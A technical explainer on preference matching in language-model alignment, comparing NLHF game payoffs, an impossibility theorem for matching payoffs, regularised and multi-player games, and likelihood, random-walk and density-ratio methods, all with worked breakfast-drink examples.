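When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural replacement is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. For example, water could be added to the choices in the population where tea beats coffee, coffee beats milk and milk beats tea, each by two thirds to one third. If 51% of people rank water below all the other drinks and 49% rank it above them, the Smith set is coffee, tea and milk. A method is Smith consistent if it gives only responses from the Smith set.

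If Ψ is continuous at ½, the game is Smith consistent if and only if Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½ and

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½)

The equation makes the game symmetric, since whatever one player gains above Ψ(½) the other loses. In a symmetric game, a Nash solution earns at least Ψ(½) against every opponent. A policy that sometimes answered "water" would earn less than Ψ(½) against an opponent that copied it but left out "water". The opponent would draw on average against the policy's other answers and have the advantage whenever the policy answered "water".

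Two reasonable-looking payoffs show what happens without symmetry. One is the logarithm of the preference, log P. In the example with water, always answering "water" earns at least log 0.49 = −0.713. An even mix of coffee, tea and milk earns −0.732 against an opponent that answers with any one of those three. The Nash solution is to answer "water" every time, although a majority prefers each of the other drinks to water.

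The other payoff is the odds, P/(1 − P). Suppose that water, juice and cocoa form a cycle of their own, with the same two-thirds majorities, and that each loses to coffee, tea and milk by 51% to 49%. With this payoff, the Nash solution gives the three less popular drinks 38% of the answers.

| Payoff | Gives the Condorcet winner | Mixes responses if there is no winner | Stays in the Smith set | Matches under BTL |
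|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, P | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log of the preference, log P | Yes | No | No | No |
| Odds, P/(1 − P) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For a payoff that is continuous at ½ and Condorcet consistent, the third column requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) to be at least 2Ψ(½). The odds meet this condition, but log P doesn't. The continuity assumption matters because Shi and colleagues find Smith-consistent payoffs that jump at ½ and aren't symmetric, such as 3 for any majority win, 0 for a tie and −1 for any loss.

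They see these results as good news for NLHF. Developers have only a trained model's estimates of the true preferences, and those estimates are in effect distorted. If the model estimates 55% where the true figure is 70%, the Condorcet winner stays the same. Smith consistency also requires the model's estimates of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) to add up to 1, which several preference models in use don't guarantee. For matching, this robustness to distortion is a fault, because a game that produces the same policy for a 51% majority and a 99% majority can't match both.

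### Two payoffs that match

Shi and colleagues then look for a payoff whose Nash solution is the target. Let α_ij be the payoff when the policy gives response i and the opponent gives response j. If the target is the only Nash solution and gives every response positive probability, its average payoff must be the same against each of the opponent's responses.

To see why, suppose the target's payoff were higher against milk than against coffee or tea. The opponent would never choose milk, so the policy would only need to balance its payoffs against coffee and tea. It could do that with many different settings of its three probabilities, so the Nash solution wouldn't be unique.

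One payoff that meets this requirement adds the two responses' target probabilities:

α_ij = π*_i + π*_j − δ_ij

Here δ_ij is 1 if the two responses are the same and 0 otherwise. For the breakfast target of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this sum payoff is:

| Policy's answer | Against coffee | Against tea | Against milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Tea | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Milk | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
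| Average under the target | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The average against coffee, for example, is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. No other policy does as well in the worst case. Every policy averages 0.38 against an opponent that plays the target, so a policy that earns more than 0.38 against one drink must earn less against another. To equal the target's worst case, a policy q must therefore earn 0.38 against all three drinks. Its payoff against drink j is π*_j − q_j plus a term that is the same for every drink, so π*_j − q_j must also be the same for every drink. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the difference is zero and q is the target.

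The sum payoff requires the actual target probabilities. A developer who had them could sample from them directly and wouldn't need a game, but a BTL reward model gives only their ratios. Suppose the probabilities of coffee, tea and milk are in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2, and the developer uses those numbers in the formula. Against coffee, tea and milk respectively, coffee then earns 9, 8 and 7, tea earns 8, 5 and 5, and milk earns 7, 5 and 3. Coffee is the best response to all three drinks, so the policy collapses to always choosing coffee.

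The other payoff uses only ratios and the number of responses, n:

α_ij = −π*_j/π*_i + n δ_ij

| Policy's answer | Against coffee | Against tea | Against milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Tea | −1.67 | 2 | −0.67 |
| Milk | −2.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Average under the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the BTL model, π*_j/π*_i is the odds that a person prefers j to i, so pairwise preferences supply everything the payoff needs except n. The target is again the only Nash solution. If the opponent picks each drink with probability proportional to 1/π*, every policy earns 0 on average. A policy can then match the target's worst-case payoff only by earning 0 against every drink, which requires its probabilities to equal the target's.

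An error in n, the number of drinks, distorts the policy. If a developer thinks there are four drinks instead of three, each 2 on the diagonal of the table becomes a 3, and the Nash solution becomes 0.4625 for coffee, 0.3075 for tea and 0.23 for milk. This is a mixture of 77.5% of the target and 22.5% of an even split. If the developer thinks there are two drinks, the solution exaggerates the majority, with 0.568 for coffee, 0.286 for tea and 0.145 for milk.

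Small relative errors in n have a limited effect, since overestimating n by 10% gives the even split a weight of at most 9%. But a developer is unlikely to know n even to within 10%, because the count must include every string in the target and no others.

This ratio payoff would also be very hard to learn from samples, even with the right n. Suppose the target is spread evenly over a million responses. Two players who both follow it give the same response about once in a million games. The payoff is 999,999 when they match and −1 otherwise. If they never matched during a training run, every sampled payoff would be −1, and the samples would give no sign that the policy could do better.

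### The impossibility theorem

These problems lead Shi and colleagues to ask for a payoff that a developer could learn in practice, under two assumptions:

- Every payoff for two identical responses is the same constant C, which doesn't depend on the target or on n.
- Every payoff for two different responses is f(π*_i/π*_j), where f is a smooth function that doesn't depend on the target or on n.

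They prove that for any such payoff, some target that gives every response a nonzero probability is not the unique Nash solution. Under the BTL model, the pairwise preference and the ratio π*_i/π*_j determine each other. The theorem therefore rules out every smooth Ψ, including those that aren't Condorcet consistent.

The proof starts from the requirement that the target earn the same average against every response j. That average is

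C π_j + Σ π_i f(π_i/π_j), summing over i ≠ j

Take two of the opponent's responses, with target probabilities a and b. Then move a tiny amount of probability between two other responses, from one with probability z to one with probability x. The new distribution is also a possible target, so the averages against the first two responses must still be equal. The rate of change of x f(x/a) as x grows is g(x/a), where g(x) = f(x) + x f′(x). Keeping the two averages equal therefore requires

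g(x/a) − g(z/a) = g(x/b) − g(z/b)

Rearranging the terms gives g(x/a) − g(x/b) = g(z/a) − g(z/b). With at least five responses, a fifth can have the remaining probability, so x and z are free to vary. The difference therefore depends only on a and b.

Shi and colleagues next argue that this difference is zero, which makes g a constant. Since g is the derivative of x f(x), integrating gives f(x) = C₃ + C₂/x. Putting this back into the average against response j gives

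C₃ + ( C + (n − 1)C₂ − C₃ ) π_j

This is the same for every j only if the bracket is zero, so C₃ = C + (n − 1)C₂ and

f(x) = C + C₂( 1/x + n − 1 )

Under the assumptions, f can't depend on n, so C₂ must be zero. Every payoff then equals C, which makes every policy a Nash solution, so the target isn't the only one.

The published proof has a gap in the step showing that the difference is zero. That step applies the relation repeatedly at ever smaller values of x and takes a limit, which works only if g approaches a finite value near zero. The function g(x) = log x has no finite limit there, but log(x/a) − log(x/b) = log(b/a) for every x, as the relation requires. So f could also contain a multiple of log x, which is the log-odds payoff.

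The averages rule out a log x term, which completes the proof. Such a term adds −log π_j − H(π) to the average against response j. In the breakfast example, that is −0.34 against coffee, 0.17 against tea and 0.58 against milk. The other terms in the average form a straight line in π_j, and a straight line can meet a logarithmic curve at no more than two points, so they can't offset the log term at three different probabilities.

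The formula for f also shows that if the payoff may depend on the number of responses, n, then for each fixed n ≥ 5 the ratio payoff is the only smooth payoff of this form that matches, up to rescaling and adding a constant.

### Continuous payoffs and questions with two answers

Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could match. Comparing games of different sizes shows that it can't. Take two responses with probabilities a and b, and subtract the average payoff against one from the average against the other. Each remaining response, with probability x, contributes

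D(x) = x ( f(x/a) − f(x/b) )

The two averages have to be equal for every target, so these contributions must add up to the same total however many responses share the remaining probability. Splitting one response with probability x + z into two, with probabilities x and z, therefore can't change the total, so D(x + z) = D(x) + D(z).

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of x. So f(x/a) − f(x/b) doesn't depend on x, which makes f a constant plus a multiple of log x. The averages rule out the log term as before, so only the useless constant payoff remains. The argument works only if f and C are the same for every n, as the theorem assumes.

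The theorem does not apply to questions with only two answers, where a simple, learnable payoff does match. This payoff is the raw preference, except that it is 1 instead of ½ when both players give the same response. If people split 70/30 between A and B, the target's average payoff is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79 against A and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 against B. The two averages are equal for any other split as well, and the target is the only Nash solution.

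This payoff no longer matches the target when there are three or more answers. For the three breakfast drinks, it gives coffee 56%, tea 31% and milk 13%, which is much closer to the target than always answering "coffee" but still gives coffee too large a share.

### Adding entropy to the game

The theorem covers games in which the payoff depends only on the two responses. It does not cover games with an entropy term, because that term depends on the probabilities each player assigns to responses. Shi and colleagues leave regularised games to future work, but at least one such game matches the distribution of human preferences.

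Use the log-odds as the payoff and give each player an entropy bonus with weight 1. The first player maximises and the second minimises

E[ log( P(y ≻ y′)/P(y′ ≻ y) ) ] + H(π) − H(π′)

Under the BTL model, the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), and the objective splits into one part for each player:

( E[r(y)] + H(π) ) − ( E[r(y′)] + H(π′) ) = KL( π′ ‖ π* ) − KL( π ‖ π* )

Each player does best by making its own divergence from the target zero, so both play the target whatever the other does. In effect, each player is solving the preference matching RLHF problem alone, so under the BTL model the game adds nothing to reward training. It also has the same problem as reward training, which is that a matching policy over all possible strings would write mostly gibberish.

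Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove a more general version in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. Suppose the payoff is f(y), a function of the policy's response y, plus a function of the opponent's response, and each player has a KL penalty with weight 1. The solution is then proportional to π_ref(y) exp(f(y)). If the payoff is the log-odds and the reference model is uniform, this solution is the matching policy. With any other reference model, it has the same bias as in RLHF.

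When the BTL model fails, the game still has exactly one solution and doesn't need a fitted reward. In the towns where 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the log-odds game with entropy gives A, B and C 43%, 32% and 25%. The softmax of the fitted reward is almost the same, at 43%, 33% and 25%. For a symmetric cycle, the game gives each response a third.

Koriyama and Liang also propose an alternative to the game, which starts with any response and repeatedly replaces it with a new one, drawn with probability proportional to π_ref(y) times the exponential of the payoff for y against the current response. If the payoff is the log-odds, preferences follow the BTL model and the reference model is uniform, a single replacement produces the target distribution from any starting point. For the towns, repeated replacement settles at 43%, 32% and 25%, the same as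 the game to the nearest percent. Koriyama and Liang prove that the results of the two methods differ very little whenever preferences are close to the BTL model.

### Why raw preferences need a different weight each time

NLHF normally uses the raw preference, and no single entropy weight makes that match. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) sets out the equations for a zero-sum game in which both players have an entropy bonus with weight w. At the unique solution, w times the log ratio of two responses' probabilities equals the difference between their average payoffs. If people split 70/30, A earns 0.2 more than B against either response (0.5 against 0.3, and 0.7 against 0.5). So

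w log( π(A)/π(B) ) = 0.2

For a 70/30 split, matching requires a log ratio of log(7/3), or 0.85, so w = 0.236. For a 90/10 split, the difference is 0.4 and the log ratio must be log 9, so w = 0.182.

| Human split | Weight that matches | Policy at w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.250 | 51/49 |
| 70/30 | 0.236 | 69/31 |
| 90/10 | 0.182 | 83/17 |
| 99/1 | 0.107 | 88/12 |

A weight of 0.25 works well when the reward gap is small. Koriyama and Liang point out that the BTL probability is then approximately ½ plus a quarter of the gap. The raw preference therefore behaves like a reward divided by 4, and the weight cancels the division. For the three breakfast drinks, this weight gives 49%, 30% and 21%, which is close to the target.

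The approximation fails when one response is much better than another. Average payoffs can differ by at most 1, so at w = 0.25 no response can be more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as any other. A language model needs much larger ratios to stop meaningless strings from crowding out sensible ones. Log-odds have no such limit, but they become infinite when a preference is unanimous, so estimated preferences must be strictly between 0 and 1.

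Developers who use a KL penalty instead of entropy can keep the text readable, but they bring back the reference model's bias. At the solution of the KL-regularised game, as Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write it, the policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( E[ P(y ≻ y′) ]/β ), with y′ drawn from π

For a 70/30 split and β = 0.236, the exponential gives the correct odds of 7/3, but the final odds are 7/3 times the reference model's odds, as in RLHF at β = 1.

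A weaker penalty moves the policy away from the reference model, but it exaggerates majority preferences and can make the game much harder to solve. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study a common method that repeatedly samples from the current policy and updates it. They construct a case in which the policy generates good responses so rarely that the method makes no useful progress until the number of samples is on the order of exp(1/(4β)). That factor is about 70 billion at β = 0.01 but only about 3 at β = 0.236, so the penalty weights that suit matching avoid the problem.

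Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, want to remove the regulariser altogether. They treat it as a source of error because it moves the policy away from the Nash solution of the original game. Matching depends on this movement, since the original solution has already collapsed under the BTL model. They prove that an existing algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights update, converges quickly without regularisation if some Nash solution gives every response a positive probability. The proof covers only games where swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the payoff, which excludes both the sum payoff and the ratio payoff.

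### Games with more than two players

The impossibility theorem also does not cover games with more players. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider a model that shows a user k responses and lets the user pick one. If 51% of people prefer A to B, NLHF always outputs A, so showing a hundred samples satisfies no more people than showing one. They prove that for any k there are populations where k samples from the NLHF policy can't guarantee a win rate noticeably above one half.

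In the alternative game, k + 1 players each give one response, and each tries to maximise the chance that a random person likes its response best. When all the players use the same equilibrium policy, there is at least a k/(k + 1) chance that a person likes one of k samples from it at least as much as a single response from any rival. With nine samples, that chance is at least 90%. No method can guarantee a higher chance in general.

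This result guarantees variety but not any particular proportions. How close the policy comes to matching depends on how the preferences arise. Suppose 70% of people always want A and 30% always want B, and players who give the same response have an equal chance of being picked. With one or two opponents, the equilibrium policy always gives A. It gives A 88% of the time with three opponents, 76% with five, and 71% with ten.

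As the number of players grows, the policy approaches 70/30. With many players, both answers are nearly always given, so a player who gives B shares B's supporters with everyone else who gives B. The two answers have equal payoffs only when the players divide in the same proportions as the people. The same reasoning applies to any number of responses, and the policy then approaches the distribution of first choices. No payoff based on pairwise preferences could achieve this, because those preferences don't determine first-choice shares. The payoff in this game depends on each person's favourite among many responses, which carries more information.

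The outcome depends heavily on the rule for ties. Cai and Zheng also analyse a version in which a player can't win with a response that another player has given. With two opponents, that version produces A 60% of the time, and with more opponents it approaches an even split.

The result also changes if the 70/30 split comes from people who all choose at random according to the same PL model, with a fresh random element for each response offered. Giving A then raises a player's chance of winning against every set of opponents, so the policy always gives A, however many players there are. Cai and Zheng haven't yet tried the game on a language model, and they have no general proof that ordinary self-play reaches the game's equilibrium with more than two players. They do show that a training method for a related two-player game, in which each side can give several responses, converges to a policy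 with the same guarantee.

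## Learning the target distribution directly from comparisons

The methods so far look for a reward or payoff whose best policy is the target distribution. A developer can instead treat the policy itself as an unknown distribution and estimate it directly from comparisons, as a pollster estimates vote shares from a sample of voters.

### Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood

Under the BTL model, the target gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so P(y ≻ y′) = π*(y) / ( π*(y) + π*(y′) ). Maximum likelihood replaces π* with the policy and adjusts the policy to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the loss is

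−log( π(y_w) / ( π(y_w) + π(y_l) ) ) = −log σ( log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) )

The DPO loss is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − β log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) )

If β = 1 and the reference model is uniform, the second logarithm is zero and the two losses are the same. A developer could therefore get the maximum likelihood loss by deleting the reference terms from DPO software and setting β to 1.

As in reward-model training, the loss on each pair is smallest when the predicted share equals the human share. The target distribution meets this condition on every pair, so no policy has a lower loss. If chains of compared pairs connect all the responses, the probability ratios within those pairs determine the whole policy, so the target is the only optimum.

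Without such chains, the loss does not fully determine the policy. Suppose labellers compare coffee with tea but never see milk. The policy (0.0625, 0.0375, 0.9) then fits the data as well as the target does, because coffee is still 5/3 as likely as tea. Language models have this problem because labellers see almost none of the possible strings. Adding a very small KL penalty towards the reference model determines the rest of the policy. If the reference model gives each drink one third, the best policy gives milk 34% and splits the rest 62.5/37.5 between coffee and tea. Where there are enough comparisons, a smaller penalty brings the policy closer to the target, whereas in RLHF it brings the policy closer to collapse.

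### Three objectives from one assumption

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) develops this approach into a general theory. It assumes that a target model exists and that people's preferences reveal it through

P(y ≻ y′) = π*(y)^γ / ( π*(y)^γ + π*(y′)^γ )

At γ = 1 this is the matching assumption. The paper treats γ as a setting that developers usually put between 0 and 1, and changing it changes the target. At γ = 0.1, a 70/30 split among people implies a target of 99.98/0.02. Comparisons can't show which γ is right, because every value fits them equally well with a different target. The paper's convergence results therefore apply to preference matching only when γ = 1.

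The paper derives three training objectives:

- Preference maximum likelihood uses the loss above, with log π multiplied by γ and an optional KL penalty.
- Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then trains the policy to reproduce its predicted percentages. A pair with a single vote can have a label such as 62.5% instead of 100%, which removes some of the pressure towards a 100/0 split.
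- Reverse KL minimisation maximises the fitted reward plus γ times the policy's entropy, again with an optional KL penalty. At γ = 1 and with no penalty, this is the preference matching RLHF objective.

With the penalty included, the best policy for the last objective is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(γ+β)) × exp( r(y)/(γ+β) )

For example, suppose people split 70/30 and the reference model splits 90/10. At γ = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy splits about 73/27, while standard RLHF with the same β gives the favourite more than 99.99%. With the entropy term, a weak penalty barely distorts the human split, but it also does little to prevent gibberish. It reduces the probability of a string with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ by a factor of only about 10⁹, and there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens.

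### How fast the estimates converge

*Beyond RLHF* proves that, for all three objectives, KL( π* ‖ π ) is with high probability at most on the order of 1/n after n comparisons, without a KL penalty. Because this is the forward KL divergence, a small value means the model has not dropped an answer that a sizable minority prefers.

The bound for preference maximum likelihood is proportional to

C log|Π| / (γ² n)

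Here |Π| is the number of policies available to training, and C is a coverage coefficient, which is large when the labelled responses give little information about the responses the target favours. For reverse KL minimisation, C multiplies only the log of the number of possible reward models, because only the reward model has to learn from the labelled pairs. If C is 100, log|Π| is 1,000 and the log of the number of possible reward models is 100, the bound falls from about 100,000/n to 11,000/n.

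The paper presents this as theoretical confirmation that RLHF tends to outperform DPO. The bounds make that explanation plausible, but a lower upper bound on a method's error doesn't prove that the error itself is lower.

The hidden constants are a bigger problem for text. They grow exponentially with R, a limit on how far log probabilities under the allowed policies can be from their average. In the earlier example with strings of ten tokens, sensible strings had to score 62 points above meaningless ones for half the answers to make sense. That requires R to be at least 31, and e³¹ is about 29 trillion. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for a short list of plausible answers than for all possible strings.

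A toy experiment supports the main claim about convergence. It used a vocabulary of ten and randomly chosen target and reference distributions. As the data grew, the error of reverse KL minimisation kept falling towards zero, while the error of RLHF levelled off above zero, even with the best β for each amount of data.

The experiments with language models measured win rates, using GPT-4 to compare Pythia models' summaries of online posts with summaries written by people. REBEL, one of the baselines, fits the policy's log probability ratios to differences in reward.

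| New objective | Baseline | Win rate at 2.8B, new / baseline (%) | Win rate at 6.9B, new / baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | DPO | 49.1 / 47.3 | 59.0 / 55.6 |
| Preference distillation | REBEL | 73.8 / 71.0 | 83.9 / 82.5 |
| Reverse KL minimisation | RLHF | 73.0 / 72.0 | 84.0 / 82.0 |

These are respectable results, but they don't test matching, since a collapsed policy can have a higher win rate than a matching one.

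### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

Coverage improves if the developer keeps collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose the initial model answers "milk" only 1% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from it, about 20 compare milk with another drink. If the first round of training raises milk to around its target share of 20%, about 320 of the next 1,000 pairs will compare milk with another drink.

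Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this effect for DPO. They assume that preferences fit the BTL model and that policies have a simple log-linear form. For any method that learns only from pairs drawn from the initial model, they prove that the worst-case error is at least on the order of C/n. If DPO instead uses fresh pairs in every round, and each batch is large enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor that does not depend on C.

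The fixed dataset needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε in the policy's parameters. The repeated version needs the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R now limits the size of the parameters. If C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the repeated version needs about 39,000 comparisons instead of a million, ignoring constants. Kim, Yun and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a distribution chosen in advance to be as informative as possible. This removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, but the distribution must be computed separately for every prompt.

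However, their version of DPO still approaches the usual DPO optimum, which is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). The same sampling strategy should help the maximum likelihood loss, but the proof gives limited support for this. It assumes that β is roughly 1/R. Without that assumption, Kim, Yun and colleagues claim an advantage only for β below 1/4, but matching needs β = 1.

Repeated training also needs a fixed reference point. REBEL normally penalises departure from the previous round's policy, so the effect of the reward builds up over rounds. After K rounds, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(K r(y)/β). With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, a 70/30 preference produces a 70/30 policy after one round and a 98.6/1.4 policy after five. Kim, Yun and colleagues avoid this by always measuring departure from the original model, or by subtracting the part of the reward that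 the policy already reflects.

In their chat experiment, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With the correction, it kept rising and reached 44.1%. The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are small and the experiment didn't measure collapse directly. DPO reached 45.4% after three rounds with fresh pairs, compared with 41.3% after three passes over a fixed set.

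### A random walk that visits responses in the right proportions

Comparisons can also define a random walk that starts at any drink. At each step, we pick one of the other drinks at random and ask a randomly chosen person which of the two they prefer. The walk moves to the new drink if they prefer it and otherwise stays where it is. For example, it moves from coffee to tea with probability ½ × 0.375 = 0.1875.

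In the long run, the walk visits the drinks in the target proportions. Suppose a large crowd of walkers is already spread over the responses according to π*. Apart from the constant chance of picking each alternative, the flow from y to y′ is

π*(y) P(y′ ≻ y) = π*(y) π*(y′) / ( π*(y) + π*(y′) )

Swapping y and y′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the flows between any two responses cancel, a property called detailed balance. The crowd's distribution therefore stays the same from one step to the next. The walk can get from any drink to any other and sometimes stays where it is, so it approaches this distribution from any starting point. Under the BTL model, the distribution is proportional to exp(r).

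Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, turned this idea into a method for scoring players and products. For n items, comparing slightly more than order n log n random pairs is enough to recover the BTL scores, and no method can do it with substantially fewer. In their simulations, the walk was as accurate as maximum likelihood, so its advantage is simplicity.

Small changes to the walk give a different distribution. Every alternative must have the same chance of being picked, and the walk must stay put when the current response wins. If it instead moved at every step, with the probabilities from each drink rescaled to add up to 1, it would visit coffee, tea and milk 37%, 34% and 29% of the time. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of network measures, describes a walk that moves from the winner to the loser. That version would spend about 19% of its time at coffee,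 32% at tea and 48% at milk.

The walk doesn't require the BTL model. In the three towns where 60% of people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the walk gives 43%, 32% and 25%, the same to the nearest percent as the log-odds game with entropy. For a symmetric cycle, it gives each response a probability of one third.

It is natural to draw each new response from the reference model, because picking uniformly from all possible strings wouldn't produce readable text. Detailed balance then gives a long-run distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)), which is the RLHF optimum at β = 1.

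### What the later Markov chain method adds

Koriyama and Liang propose a chain that weights each draw by its payoff against the current response, so it doesn't need a separate decision to move or stay. If the payoff is the log-odds, the chain has the same long-run distribution under the BTL model as the walk above, including the reference model's bias.

They prove that each step shrinks the distance to the long-run distribution by at least a constant factor, which depends on how closely differences between rewards can fit the payoffs. In the three towns, the best-fitting rewards give the log-odds with an error of 0.135, so each step leaves at most 13.5% of the remaining distance, and two steps leave less than 2%. For a symmetric cycle with two-thirds majorities, the error is log 2, and a step may leave as much as 69%.

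When preferences are close to the BTL model, the first step from the reference model gives nearly the same policy as RLHF would if each response's reward were its average payoff against the reference model. The second step makes the main correction for preference cycles, so a developer could stop there if each step takes a lot of resources.

Koriyama and Liang also suggest letting users step through the chain until they like a response. Their example has three people whose rankings form a cycle. Someone who draws from an even mix of the three responses needs three draws on average to get their favourite. Someone who always moves to the response that beats the current one by the most needs two. But drawing from the even mix without repeating rejected responses would also take two draws on average, so the example isn't strong evidence for the chain. The work is theoretical, and sampling each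 step with a real language model is still an open problem.

### Turning the walk into a game

The random walk also yields a payoff for a two-player game. When the policy gives response i and the opponent gives a different response j, let the payoff be

α_ij = P(y_j ≻ y_i)

When both give response j, let it be

α_jj = −Σ P(y_k ≻ y_j), summing over k ≠ j

For the breakfast drinks, the payoffs are:

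| Policy's answer | Against coffee | Against tea | Against milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.661 | 0.375 | 0.286 |
| Tea | 0.625 | −1.025 | 0.400 |
| Milk | 0.714 | 0.600 | −1.314 |
| Average under the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average against coffee is 0.5 × (−0.661) + 0.3 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.714 = 0. Each average is the flow of walkers into a drink minus the flow out. These flows are equal under the target distribution, so all three averages are zero.

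The target is also the only Nash solution. Every row adds up to zero, so any policy averages 0 against an opponent who picks the drinks evenly. A policy q can therefore equal the target's worst case only by scoring exactly 0 against each drink. Let j be the drink with the largest ratio q_j/π*_j, and let m be that ratio. The flow out of j is m times its value under the target, and the flow in is smaller than the flow out unless every other drink has the same ratio. A payoff of 0 against j requires the two flows to be equal, so all the ratios are the same and q is the target.

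Shi and colleagues don't consider this payoff, but the direct calculation above shows that it works for any number of responses under the BTL model. Their impossibility theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem assumes that every pair of identical responses gets the same payoff, and here that payoff varies. The payoffs for different responses still meet the theorem's conditions.

Like the ratio payoff, this payoff is very hard to learn from samples, because two sampled texts are almost never identical and training would rarely include the diagonal. Estimating the diagonal separately means adding up preferences over every possible response, which in effect requires knowing how many there are. Training without the diagonal would push the policy toward answers that lose, because the other payoffs reward them. In the breakfast game, replacing the diagonal with ½ makes the Nash solution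 answer "milk" every time.

### Density-ratio methods

Other methods start from two sets of responses, those that labellers preferred and those they rejected, with distributions p⁺ and p⁻. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) trains the policy to reproduce p⁺ by estimating the ratio between the two distributions. It doesn't assume the BTL model or any other model of how people choose, and with enough data the policy converges to p⁺.

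*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) uses "true human preference" for p⁺, the distribution of responses that annotators marked as preferred. This generally differs from π*. If annotators see each pair of breakfast drinks equally often, coffee makes up 45% of the preferred responses, tea 33% and milk 23%. This is flatter than the target because milk has to beat only one drink at a time, rather than coffee and tea together.

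The distribution p⁺ also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. If 80% of the comparisons are between tea and milk, and the other two pairs make up 10% each, the preferred responses are 13% coffee, 52% tea and 35% milk. People's tastes haven't changed, and coffee still wins most of its comparisons. Maximum likelihood would recover 0.5 for coffee, 0.3 for tea and 0.2 for milk from the same data.

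When labellers compare two independent draws from the reference model, p⁺(y) equals 2π_ref(y) times the chance that y beats another draw, so p⁺(y) is at most twice π_ref(y). An answer that 30% of people want, but that the reference model produces only 1% of the time, would have a probability of at most 2% under p⁺.

Under the PL model, p⁺ does equal the target in two cases. One is a question with only two possible answers, if every comparison shows both. The other is data in which each person sees all the responses and picks a favourite. The preferred responses are then a direct sample of first choices.

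The original density-ratio loss is unstable because p⁻/p⁺ can become arbitrarily large. Its developers stabilise it with a transformation that invalidates the proof of convergence. Takahashi and colleagues instead estimate p⁺/π_ref. They assume the reference model is a mixture of p⁺ and p⁻ in which p⁺ has weight α, so this ratio can't exceed 1/α. Their method keeps the convergence guarantee, and its error bound shrinks as 1/√N + 1/√M for N preferred and M rejected responses.

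For long text, the guarantee is weaker than it appears. It limits the average squared difference between the probabilities that the target and the policy assign to a response. If each preferred response has a target probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰, a policy that never produces any of them has an error of only about 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) extend this kind of training from pairs to rankings. Their optimal policy multiplies the reference model by a function of how often a response appears near the top of a ranking rather than near the bottom. They prove that this policy can order responses correctly if β is small enough, but not that it gives them the right probabilities. Their theory also assumes that a single underlying score decides every comparison, so there is no disagreement to match.

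*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) aims to recover the underlying distribution by estimating the gradient of its log density from comparisons, then applying modern density estimators. The method represented people's beliefs better than earlier estimators did, but it doesn't apply directly to strings of tokens because this gradient requires continuous quantities.

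## Training towards a known distribution of answers

Sometimes a developer already knows the target distribution. A survey may show that 70% of people choose answer A and 30% choose answer B, or a user may ask for answers in stated proportions. The developer then doesn't have to infer the distribution from comparisons. The possible answers also form a short list, so the huge number of meaningless strings no longer matters. The developer only has to make the model give each answer at the right rate.

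Three distributions are easy to confuse. A model's token probabilities are those it assigns to the option letters before it writes one. Its sampled distribution is how often it gives each answer across many runs. Its stated distribution is the percentages it writes when asked how a population would answer. The first two agree if the model replies with a single letter at temperature 1, the setting that leaves token probabilities unchanged. They can differ if the model reasons first, because it may settle on an answer before writing the letter. Preference matching concerns the sampled distribution because users receive sampled answers.

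### Stated and sampled answers

The simplest way to compare two distributions is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other:

TV(π, π*) = ½ Σ |π(y) − π*(y)|

A 90/10 policy is 0.2 away from a 70/30 target, and a policy that always answers A is 0.3 away.

Researchers noticed early that tuned models concentrate on one opinion. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 survey questions with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. In one example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Later models still give mostly one answer when sampled repeatedly, but they can often state the distribution of human answers much more accurately.

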